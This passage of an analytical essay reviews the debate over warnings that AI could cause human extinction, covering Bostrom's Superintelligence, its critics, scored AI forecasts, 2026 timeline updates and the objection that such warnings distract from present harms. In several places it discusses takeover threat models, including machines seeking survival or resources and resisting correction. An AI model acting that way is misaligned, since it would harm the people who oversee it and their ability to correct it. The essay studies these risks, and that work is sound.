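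Geist's objection is a real one because he named the premise he rejected and gave evidence. But his argument from worst cases is weaker than it looks. People face the same mathematical limits and, as he said himself, get by with fallible shortcuts. A machine with better shortcuts could outdo us without solving every problem. The evidence on proteins partly supports each side. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins accurately, but only after training on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

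Geist expected a machine's goals to mutate into something like the urge to survive and reproduce. If he is right, Bostrom's remedy of choosing a safe goal at the start will fail, and people will face a machine that tries to survive at their expense. Geist presented this as a flaw in the book, and it is one, but it also implies a greater danger.

### Musk, Hawking and the open letter

Famous people began to endorse the warning while the reviews were still coming out.

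| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2014 | The Financial Times reviews *Superintelligence* |
| 17 July 2014 | The Guardian reviews it |
| Early August 2014 | Elon Musk recommends the book on Twitter and calls AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" |
| 9 August 2014 | The Economist reviews it |
| December 2014 | Stephen Hawking tells the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" |
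| January 2015 | AI researchers publish an open letter, Musk gives $10 million for safety research, and Bill Gates says he is concerned too |

A blogger who had briefed Gates at Microsoft objected in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that none of the three men was an AI researcher. That is a fair reason to give their opinions little weight as expert testimony. Hawking's expertise was in black holes, and his sentence to the BBC contains no argument a reader could check.

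The blogger behind Slate Star Codex quoted Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the frightening forecasts confused intelligence with autonomy. The blog's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded to such criticism by listing researchers who shared the concern. One was David McAllester, a fellow of the field's main American association, whose work had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue. The list disproves the idea that only outsiders were worried, but it can't show how common the worry was, because the blogger picked people who had it.

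Supporters of Bostrom soon began correcting the coverage. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) argued that the danger did not lie in malice. The article also predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than AI scientists typically expected. It called for research to begin early, on the grounds that the research would take several decades.

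The open letter shows how headlines could change the impression a mild document gave. On 2 January 2015, about 70 researchers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a three-day conference on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute organised it and invited no reporters. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the letter that followed, described recent progress, mentioned "potential pitfalls" and called for work on "maximizing the societal benefit of AI".

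CNET presented the letter as a plea to protect humanity from machines, and BBC News presented it as a promise to rein in AI research. The BBC's version was plainly false, since the letter called for more research into making AI beneficial. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter, and that reporters kept recycling remarks by Musk and Hawking instead. The article ended with nearly the same remark McCarthy had made in 1983, that journalists hold readers by threatening them with death.

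But the writer also overcorrected. He called the letter "bloodless", accused journalists of lying and treated superintelligence as the worry of an extreme minority, although the research document published with the letter had a section on it. After Musk announced his $10 million donation, which the Future of Life Institute would distribute, the writer added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

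Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped write the letter, told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", but he was concerned that systems with high-level goals might achieve them by "something dramatically different than you could anticipate". This is Bostrom's paperclip problem on a smaller scale, so the two sides were closer than the headlines or the complaint suggested. Selman also doubted whether computers would become great programmers or mathematicians and thought the barriers might be fundamental, though the proofs of 2026 have shown that his doubt about mathematics was misplaced.

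By mid-2015 the subject had spread well beyond Baum's small circle. In *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, Jones (2015) studied the websites of four newspapers in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. He observed that recent reporting had shifted from AI already in use to machines that might overtake people.

### The New Yorker profile

In November 2015 The New Yorker led an issue with a 12,000-word profile of Bostrom by Raffi Khatchadourian, who reported that the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit had received *Superintelligence* as an important work. Conn (2015) wrote in *From The New Yorker*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, that Bostrom had planned a book on every threat to human survival until the chapter on AI became its focus.

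Khatchadourian compared Bostrom's interest in extinction to an insurance agent's interest in risk. He wrote that Bostrom considers extinction almost infinitely bad, so he values even the smallest reduction in its probability almost infinitely. This reasoning is suspect because it would justify nearly any expense against nearly any imagined disaster. The warning about AI can be defended without this reasoning. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, ordinary prudence is enough to justify heeding the warning, and the argument should be about whether 5% is right.

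The attention was accompanied by funding. Pickles reported in *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'*, an Oxford University news item, that in the same fortnight the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for a new research centre in Cambridge on the future of AI.

### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni thought the press was listening to the wrong people, so he polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of them, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

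| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, under a headline to the effect that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows together and reported that 92% of the fellows put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also printed some of their comments, which are reproduced in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. One fellow wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never." Another called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" whose institute existed to find threats, and was tempted to call him "the 'Donald Trump' of AI".

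Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts for a date, not whether they saw a threat, and had inferred that those who chose a distant date were not worried. Russell, one of the best-known worriers, had himself answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as evidence that experts weren't worried. Bostrom would have been counted the same way, since he had written that he thought the experts' dates were, if anything, too early.

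Dafoe and Russell said the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That overstates the data a little, because people can expect something without thinking it inevitable. They also asked whether we should ignore climate change if its worst effects are more than 25 years away. They recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about his own field, but not how often that happens.

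Etzioni had also complained that pessimists overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that people can study AI's risks without overlooking its benefits, just as nuclear engineers can study meltdowns without overlooking the value of cheap electricity.

Dafoe and Russell had better evidence about danger, from a survey in which Bostrom asked the 100 most cited AI researchers how human-level machines would affect humanity. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that the effect would be bad or catastrophic. This addresses the question in Etzioni's headline, although the figure combines "on balance bad" with extinction, and Dafoe and Russell didn't say how many of the 100 had replied. Their byline also left out that Dafoe was a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which the institute mentioned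 in its own announcement. Readers might have liked to know that, but it has no bearing on Etzioni's question.

Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said Bostrom had already accepted an apology he sent by email. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still maintained that scientists should assess the risk with data and that his survey had contributed some.

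The survey is decent evidence for a narrower claim, that few senior AI researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence by 2041. Even this is uncertain, because 113 fellows didn't reply. If all of them would have answered "never", the share giving that answer would rise from 25% to 69%, and if none would have, it would fall to 10%. The widest answer also groups researchers who expect superintelligence in 26 years with those who expect it in 500. And the dates don't show whether the fellows thought the machines would be safe.

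According to a forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, Etzioni later published a list of warning signs that general AI was approaching, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that pass limited versions of the Turing test. This was more useful to his readers because he stated in advance what would change his mind, which gave them a way to check his scepticism.

### *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*

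The next two authors were harder to dismiss as outsiders to science. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, published *Life 3.0* in 2017. The Seattle radio station KUOW interviewed him together with Etzioni and presented both as optimists. Etzioni said people were too afraid, and Tegmark wanted more discussion of what future to aim for. They agreed that *The Terminator* was probably a poor guide. Listeners could have missed that Tegmark considered the danger serious. In his endorsement of Bostrom's book, he had called averting it one of humanity's greatest challenges.

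Old objections also returned. Michael Shermer, a well-known sceptic of pseudoscience, seemed to believe that a superintelligence would need consciousness or emotions to threaten anyone, three years after Bostrom had set that question aside. A writer defended the concern about superintelligence against him in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which had earlier printed Geist's attack.

After Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), critics could no longer complain that the people who worried about AI didn't work in it. Russell argued that his own field was repeating King Midas's mistake by building machines to pursue fixed goals. Reviewers in the Guardian and the Financial Times admired the book. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who thinks people overestimate AI, challenged it in The New York Times, doubting that a superintelligent machine could lack the common sense to see what its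 makers had meant.

The answer to Mitchell is that understanding an instruction doesn't give a machine any reason to follow its spirit. A tax lawyer may know exactly what the legislature intended and still look for the loophole. Bostrom had stated the general principle that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Mitchell's point is a stronger objection to the claim that good goals are hard to build. If engineers can make a system try to do what people mean, its common sense will help. Russell himself proposed machines that learn what people want instead of assuming they already know.

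### Weighing the explanations

Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) credited Bostrom's book, more than any other, with moving concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". Critics and supporters have given several reasons for the book's success.

Bostrom's academic position clearly helped. Geist wrote that academics had largely dismissed Kurzweil and Yudkowsky until Bostrom brought similar ideas into mainstream debate, and that Bostrom freely acknowledged his debt to Yudkowsky. Barrat had presented many of the same ideas a year earlier, but without an Oxford post or a university press as his publisher. Editors can't check every argument in new books, so they can reasonably use a publisher's reputation to decide what to review, though it is a poor reason to believe what a book says.

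Famous endorsers explain less of the book's serious reception than people often suppose. The Financial Times and the Guardian reviewed the book before Musk tweeted about it. Musk and Hawking probably account for much of the later news coverage, which most often got the argument wrong. Musk also recommended the book because it had impressed him, so his endorsement was partly a result of its success.

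Progress in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, persuaded people in the industry more than it persuaded reviewers. Google bought the AI company DeepMind for $400 million early in 2014, between the publication of the two books. A DeepMind program had taught itself to play Atari games, some of them better than any person, and Geist thought videos of it had helped to convince Musk and Hawking. But Henderson stressed how limited the machines were, and the Economist's reviewer thought superintelligence remote. The fellows Etzioni surveyed received his questions in the month that DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and none of those who replied expected superintelligence within ten years.

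Dafoe and Russell attributed the impact of *Superintelligence* to its clear explanation of why a superintelligence might do terrible harm and why work should start early. They were not neutral, but the reviews support their explanation. Bostrom had already addressed the two easiest objections, that machines aren't conscious and that they aren't coming soon. He also spent half of his book on how to control a superintelligence, while Barrat had spent half a chapter on it, so reviewers who found the danger plausible could recommend a programme of research.

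Two books are too few to show whether Superintelligence got a more serious hearing because of its argument or because of Bostrom's more prestigious position. The later reviews suggest that both mattered, in different ways. Bostrom's position got him read by people who would probably not have read Barrat's book, but Searle, Geist and the fellow who compared him to Trump still criticized him. Geist's criticism is the most worth reading today, because Bostrom had written down his premises clearly enough for Geist, a historian of nuclear weapons, to say which ones he thought were false.

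## How strong is the objection that earlier forecasts failed?

Weizenbaum and Henderson both objected that earlier forecasts had failed. In 1983 Weizenbaum answered the Japanese project by recalling what Simon and Newell had promised in 1958. In 2014 Henderson reminded Guardian readers that hopes for AI had already collapsed once, in the 1960s.

Critics can cite many failed forecasts. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, begins with Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

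In its strongest form, the objection is that new forecasts should be judged by the record of old ones. Leading experts named dates by which machines would match humans, and those dates passed without such a machine. Unless something sets today's expert forecasts apart, readers should expect them to fail about as often. People sensibly reason this way about a builder who finished his last six jobs late. But the builder did finish those jobs, and a computer did eventually win at chess, so a missed date doesn't show that the predicted event will never happen.

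### Scoring the books

A forecast can be scored fairly only if it states a capability and a date, and anyone can check the outcome. A forecast that comes true after its date counts as a miss here, as does a sceptic's estimate if the capability arrives sooner than estimated. The Archive can't supply a fair sample, because it collects only failed and open forecasts. Most of the forecasts below come from books that reviewers argued about, and are included whether or not they came true. The exceptions are two by Yudkowsky, which a critic picked out as bad forecasts.

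| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's planners, as reported in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) | Computers that reason with expert knowledge, making at least 100 million logical inferences a second | Early 1990s | Missed: fast parallel machines, but no leap in reasoning |
| Moravec, 1988 | "A general-purpose robot usable in the home" | 1998 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer as powerful as a brain | 2010 | Met by 2004 |
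| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence "common within fifty years" | 2038 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | A computer beats people at chess | 2000 | Met in 1997 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Machines equal human intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology, "no later than 2010" | 2010 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His own team's AI surpasses people, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | 2020 at the latest | Missed |

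Moravec's record is the most instructive because he kept it himself. His *Mind Children* forecast a household robot on page 23, according to a reader who reviewed the book almost twenty years later and still didn't have one. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec admitted that this forecast had failed. He then wrote "this time for sure!" and predicted small home vacuum robots by 2005 and multipurpose robots by 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, but the forecast of multipurpose robots failed again.

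Moravec's date for human-level machines kept moving. In 1978 he thought a crash programme might succeed in as little as ten years. In 1988 he expected humanlike performance from a $10,000 computer in forty years, and in 1998 he still put it forty years away, this time on a $1,000 computer. People who make the track-record objection would expect the date to keep receding like this. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec defended his early dates by saying they had depended on somebody spending billions of dollars, which nobody did. He had also raised his estimate of the computing power a brain needs from 10 trillion operations a second to 100 trillion.

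Moravec did much better on hardware. In 2004 engineers at Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $6 million. This met his 1988 forecast six years early and for less money. The machine did not bring human-level intelligence, so he was right about the computers but too hopeful about how soon anyone would know what to run on them. Critics often merge his forecast for hardware with his forecast for human-level intelligence. The Archive describes Moravec as promising "humanlike abilities by around 2010", and in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI for about the same year. But *Mind Children* gave 2010 as the date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer.

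Kurzweil's forecasts that have come due look better. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he correctly predicted in 1999 that airborne drones would be common in war by 2009. In 2010 he scored his own accuracy at 86%, but some outsiders have scored it much lower. These scores depend heavily on how the scorer treats vague wording, so a forecaster's scoring of his own predictions is weak evidence. His 2029 date for human-level machines is still three years away.

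Yudkowsky's failed forecasts matter because he now warns of extinction with great confidence. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, found that until at least 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly and to wipe out humanity by default. Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time, and he has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That is reasonable for his opinions, but the forecasts still count as failures.

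A later example, more relevant to AI, comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights building "a brain in a box in a basement". Recent progress has instead taken enormous amounts of data and computing power. Yudkowsky's current claim about superintelligence gives no date, so his old dates can't refute it. They are a good reason not to take his certainty on trust. Garfinkel concluded only that, and still thought the risk deserved extremely serious attention.

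### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics seldom give dates. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to Kurzweil, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that people might have built superintelligent AI "a century hence" but thought it less likely than commonly supposed. That forecast could count as a failure only if superintelligent AI arrived early. A list of failed predictions will therefore come mostly from enthusiasts, even if the sceptics' judgment is no better.

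Surveys and forecasting tournaments partly solve this problem because the organisers record everyone's answers before the event. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated in a survey when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

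Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared these and other forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he had a stake in the result, but he also reported his own errors. He had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Most forecasters expected less, and the actual score was 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026 on a measure of how long a software task it can complete reliably, and it did so in April.

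Individual critics were no better at predicting progress in mathematics. When Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress there in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Penrose's claim that computers would never achieve mathematical insight had no deadline, but it now looks just as wrong.

A single surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster who gave it a 2.3% chance, because events with that probability should happen about one time in 43. A run of surprises in the same direction is harder to excuse.

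By the same rule, sceptics also had some clear successes. Weizenbaum and McCarthy were right about the Japanese project. None of the fellows who answered Etzioni in 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years, and it did not arrive in that time. Todd found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous website that grades the "loudest" public predictions. It had settled five by September, and four were misses. The misses included Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Musk's that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

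The one success on that list was the Olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters had thought very unlikely. Earlier enthusiasts usually expected advances too soon. Since about 2022, cautious forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics and programming, and the boldest enthusiasts have still expected machines to replace people too soon.

### What a run of misses shows

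Suppose a reader thinks AI forecasters are equally likely to have a good method, which gets the decade right 70% of the time, or a useless one, which gets it right 10% of the time by luck. Before looking at any record, the reader should give a new date a 40% chance of being right. After four failed dates, that chance should fall to about 11%, assuming each forecast was an independent test of the method.

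- A good method would miss four times in a row with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.
- A useless method would do so with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%.
- The second figure is 81 times the first, so the odds are now 81 to 1 that the method is useless.
- The chance that the next date is right falls from 40% to about 11%, hardly better than luck.

The reader should now mostly ignore the forecasters, but still needs to estimate whether and when the machine will be built. Suppose the reader began with a 10% chance that it would never be built and a 10% chance that it would arrive in each of the next nine decades. Four decades pass without it. The six remaining possibilities were equally likely, so each now has a one-in-six chance, or about 17%. The chance of "never" has risen from 10% to 17%, and so has the chance that the machine arrives in the next decade. The chance that it arrives in one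 of the five remaining decades is 83%.

The numbers are invented, and a reader who started with more doubt would still have more doubt after the calculation. The calculation also assumes that the four failures were independent. If they shared a cause, they should count more like a single failure.

Moravec thought the earlier forecasts failed for one reason, a shortage of computing power. By his account, AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades, while matching a brain would take millions of times more. In a 1998 reply to critics, he said that the field had never had enough money for a supercomputer, and that McCarthy and others had taught their students they didn't need one. If he was right, the failures between the 1950s and the 1980s are weak evidence about forecasts made after the shortage ended. Recent progress has depended heavily on computing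 power, which supports him. A critic can fairly answer that every generation of enthusiasts has had a reason why its forecast was different, and Moravec's own forecast of household robots shows how such a reason can fail. Readers therefore have to check whether the reason is true, not just count failed forecasts.

### Why extinction warnings are different

Critics sometimes add that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. But if a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so any list of past warnings will show only failures.

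Suppose experts issued ten warnings of human extinction in a century, and each had a 10% chance of being right. Humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If each warning had only a 0.1% chance of being right, the chance of survival would be about 99%. In either case, if humanity survived, reviewers would count ten false alarms.

Our survival may still be modest evidence that the warnings were wrong, because it is nearly three times as likely in the safer case. Some philosophers reply that it isn't evidence either way, because nobody could have observed the alternative. That dispute is unresolved, but even a factor of three is small compared with the factor of 81 in the earlier example.

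The warnings can still be criticised, because most of them depend on earlier steps that people would survive and could record. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology warning failed because the machines never arrived, as people could see in 2010. With AI, people can check whether machines become more capable on schedule, whether they seek resources that nobody gave them and whether they resist correction. An author also can't cite the lack of records from survivors as support for a warning, because that gap only removes one argument against it.

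### The forecasts of November 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, has one of the better forecasting records among enthusiasts. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a blogger who helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, AI 2027, called the 2021 scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the first four of those years. Others have also praised the forecast. Todd reports that events have since moved 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027.

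Kokotajlo's group has since changed its dates several times. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he moved his middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without it. Kokotajlo, who had been the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of such an AI before 2029.

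Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and from this Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

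Their model had badly underestimated the pace of progress. They offered tentative explanations but said they couldn't reach strong conclusions. They also tried several simpler ways of extending recent trends. Most gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one gave mid-2028. The agreement among these methods is limited evidence, because several of them rely on the same few months of data from one company.

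Tadepalli (2026) wrote in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that he had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind. He pointed out that METR had studied how much AI speeds up AI research, but not whether a machine that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. He also distrusted informal polls at Anthropic in which staff used emoji to report how much faster AI made their work, with figures as high as 12 times. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should dismiss 98% of its researchers before giving up its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers how many colleagues they would give up to keep AI, the typical answer was 40%, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

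Tadepalli's scepticism is much better than a list of old failures because he names the step he doubts and gives a figure that others can check. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported the more dramatic claim to Defense One readers that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

Unlike Moravec's date, which kept moving later, these dates have come closer. That removes one reason to doubt them, but they could still be wrong. Anyone will be able to check them by the end of 2027.

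### Insiders and responsible sceptics

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argued that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong and that working there makes them less reliable. The four misses in the AI Forecast Ledger support the first claim. Todd's comparison counts against the second, at least for the past 18 months. He found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months took six to eighteen, but that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress by more.

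Ball's objection about extinction was stronger. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic engineer, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10% or more, and Ball complained that nobody seemed curious how he had arrived at the number. Accurately predicting next year's programming tools shows that someone understands programming tools, but it is weak evidence that they can estimate the odds of human extinction, so reporters should ask for the reasoning.

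The philosopher Dan Williams described a more careful position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He wrote that a responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't claim it is about to hit a wall. The sceptic still starts from the idea that "crazy things rarely happen", and expects machines to improve themselves more slowly, and to change the world more gradually, than enthusiasts do. Williams leans towards this view, but concedes that he knows of no decisive argument for it and that its best arguments dispute only the speed and scale of the change, not its direction.

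The failure of earlier forecasts gives readers good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but it is not by itself a reason to stop preparing for it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He thought a good plan had to work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year.

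## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms or advertise the product?

Since 2023 many critics have argued that extinction warnings draw money and attention away from the people AI already harms (the distraction objection). Others argue that the warnings help sell AI by making it look powerful (the marketing objection). Both objections spread quickly once the heads of AI companies began issuing the warnings themselves.

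### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Elon Musk signed it. Yudkowsky replied in Time that a pause was too little. He wanted governments to shut down the largest AI projects everywhere and to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Weiss-Blatt (2023), who researches media coverage of technology, mocked him on her blog by making the airstrike his middle name. Hinton left Google that spring to speak more freely about the dangers.

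A one-sentence statement appeared at the end of May. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of the major AI companies and, according to Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, more than 100 professors of AI.

Critics were answering extinction warnings before the statement appeared. In mid-May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. The best-known reply, a June editorial in the science journal Nature, argued that doomsday talk did harm in two ways. First, the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, the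 talk lets a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In The Conversation, a group of AI scientists called superintelligence even more speculative than human-level AI and added that we could no more understand it than an ant can understand us, though that comparison offers little reassurance.

Before the letters appeared, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already said that stories of superintelligence might draw attention from more pressing issues. One said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books are full of wonderful stories, which make the danger easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest danger.

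The speakers were different in 2023. Bostrom was selling a book in 2014, but he wasn't building AI. When Sam Altman of OpenAI warned of extinction, anyone could ask why he didn't stop building AI. Critics can answer that the warnings distract from present harms or advertise the product, without saying which step of the argument for AI risk is wrong.

### Testing the distraction objection

The distraction objection assumes that attention to AI's dangers is limited, that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms rather than from unrelated topics such as football or celebrity news, and that present harms deserve that attention more.

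The second premise is a causal claim, so testing it requires comparing people who have seen the warnings with similar people who haven't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, made that comparison in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers sorted people into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that tone wouldn't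 differ between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed those ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted here because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Scientists usually look for a value below 0.05.

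| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
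| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harms rose, mostly by amounts that could easily be chance, whereas distraction should have lowered them. The seventh fell by 0.42 in the second study, just short of statistical significance. The third study, which had more people, found a slight rise instead, so the fall was probably due to chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

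The paper's title slightly overstates the finding. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, and Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that concern for the long term doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of the present. Both statements fit the data better. Five headlines seen once are also very different from three years of news, and people using a rating scale can give every danger a high score. The researchers also collected rankings, which force people to choose, but they based their verdict on the ratings.

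A larger gap is that the participants were members of the public. Editors and legislators have to choose between topics because front pages and hearings are limited. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against the simple claim that warnings distract individuals, but leaves open what happens to regulators' attention, funding and the choice of experts. Testing that would mean tracking how many hearings, grants or front pages went to a present harm such as biased software before and after May 2023, and comparing the results with a country or newspaper where the warnings got less attention.

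There is little evidence about whether extinction warnings distract legislators from present harms, and some of it does not support the objection. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though it would not rule out catastrophe. The Lords were not distracted, since they heard the warnings and still put the nearer dangers first, but they are only one body.

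Critics also disagree about how the warnings affected regulation. Nature's editors thought the warnings weakened the case for regulating AI. In an essay for Freethink, Weiss-Blatt complained that stringent AI bills appeared around the world after the panic. Both could be right if legislators wrote rules for hypothetical systems and neglected existing ones, but a critic who argues this has to show which present harm went unregulated as a result.

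### Which harms deserve the attention?

Even if extinction warnings did draw attention away from present harms, that would be a problem only if present harms deserved the attention more. Whether they do depends partly on how likely extinction is, which is the question the objection was supposed to avoid.

Replying to Nature's editorial, the philosopher Huw Price argued in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real risk at about one in 100.

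Price suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. That rate is roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, based on about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. This figure is an opinion, not a measurement, but it would have to be about half a million times too high for the risk to fall within Price's limit.

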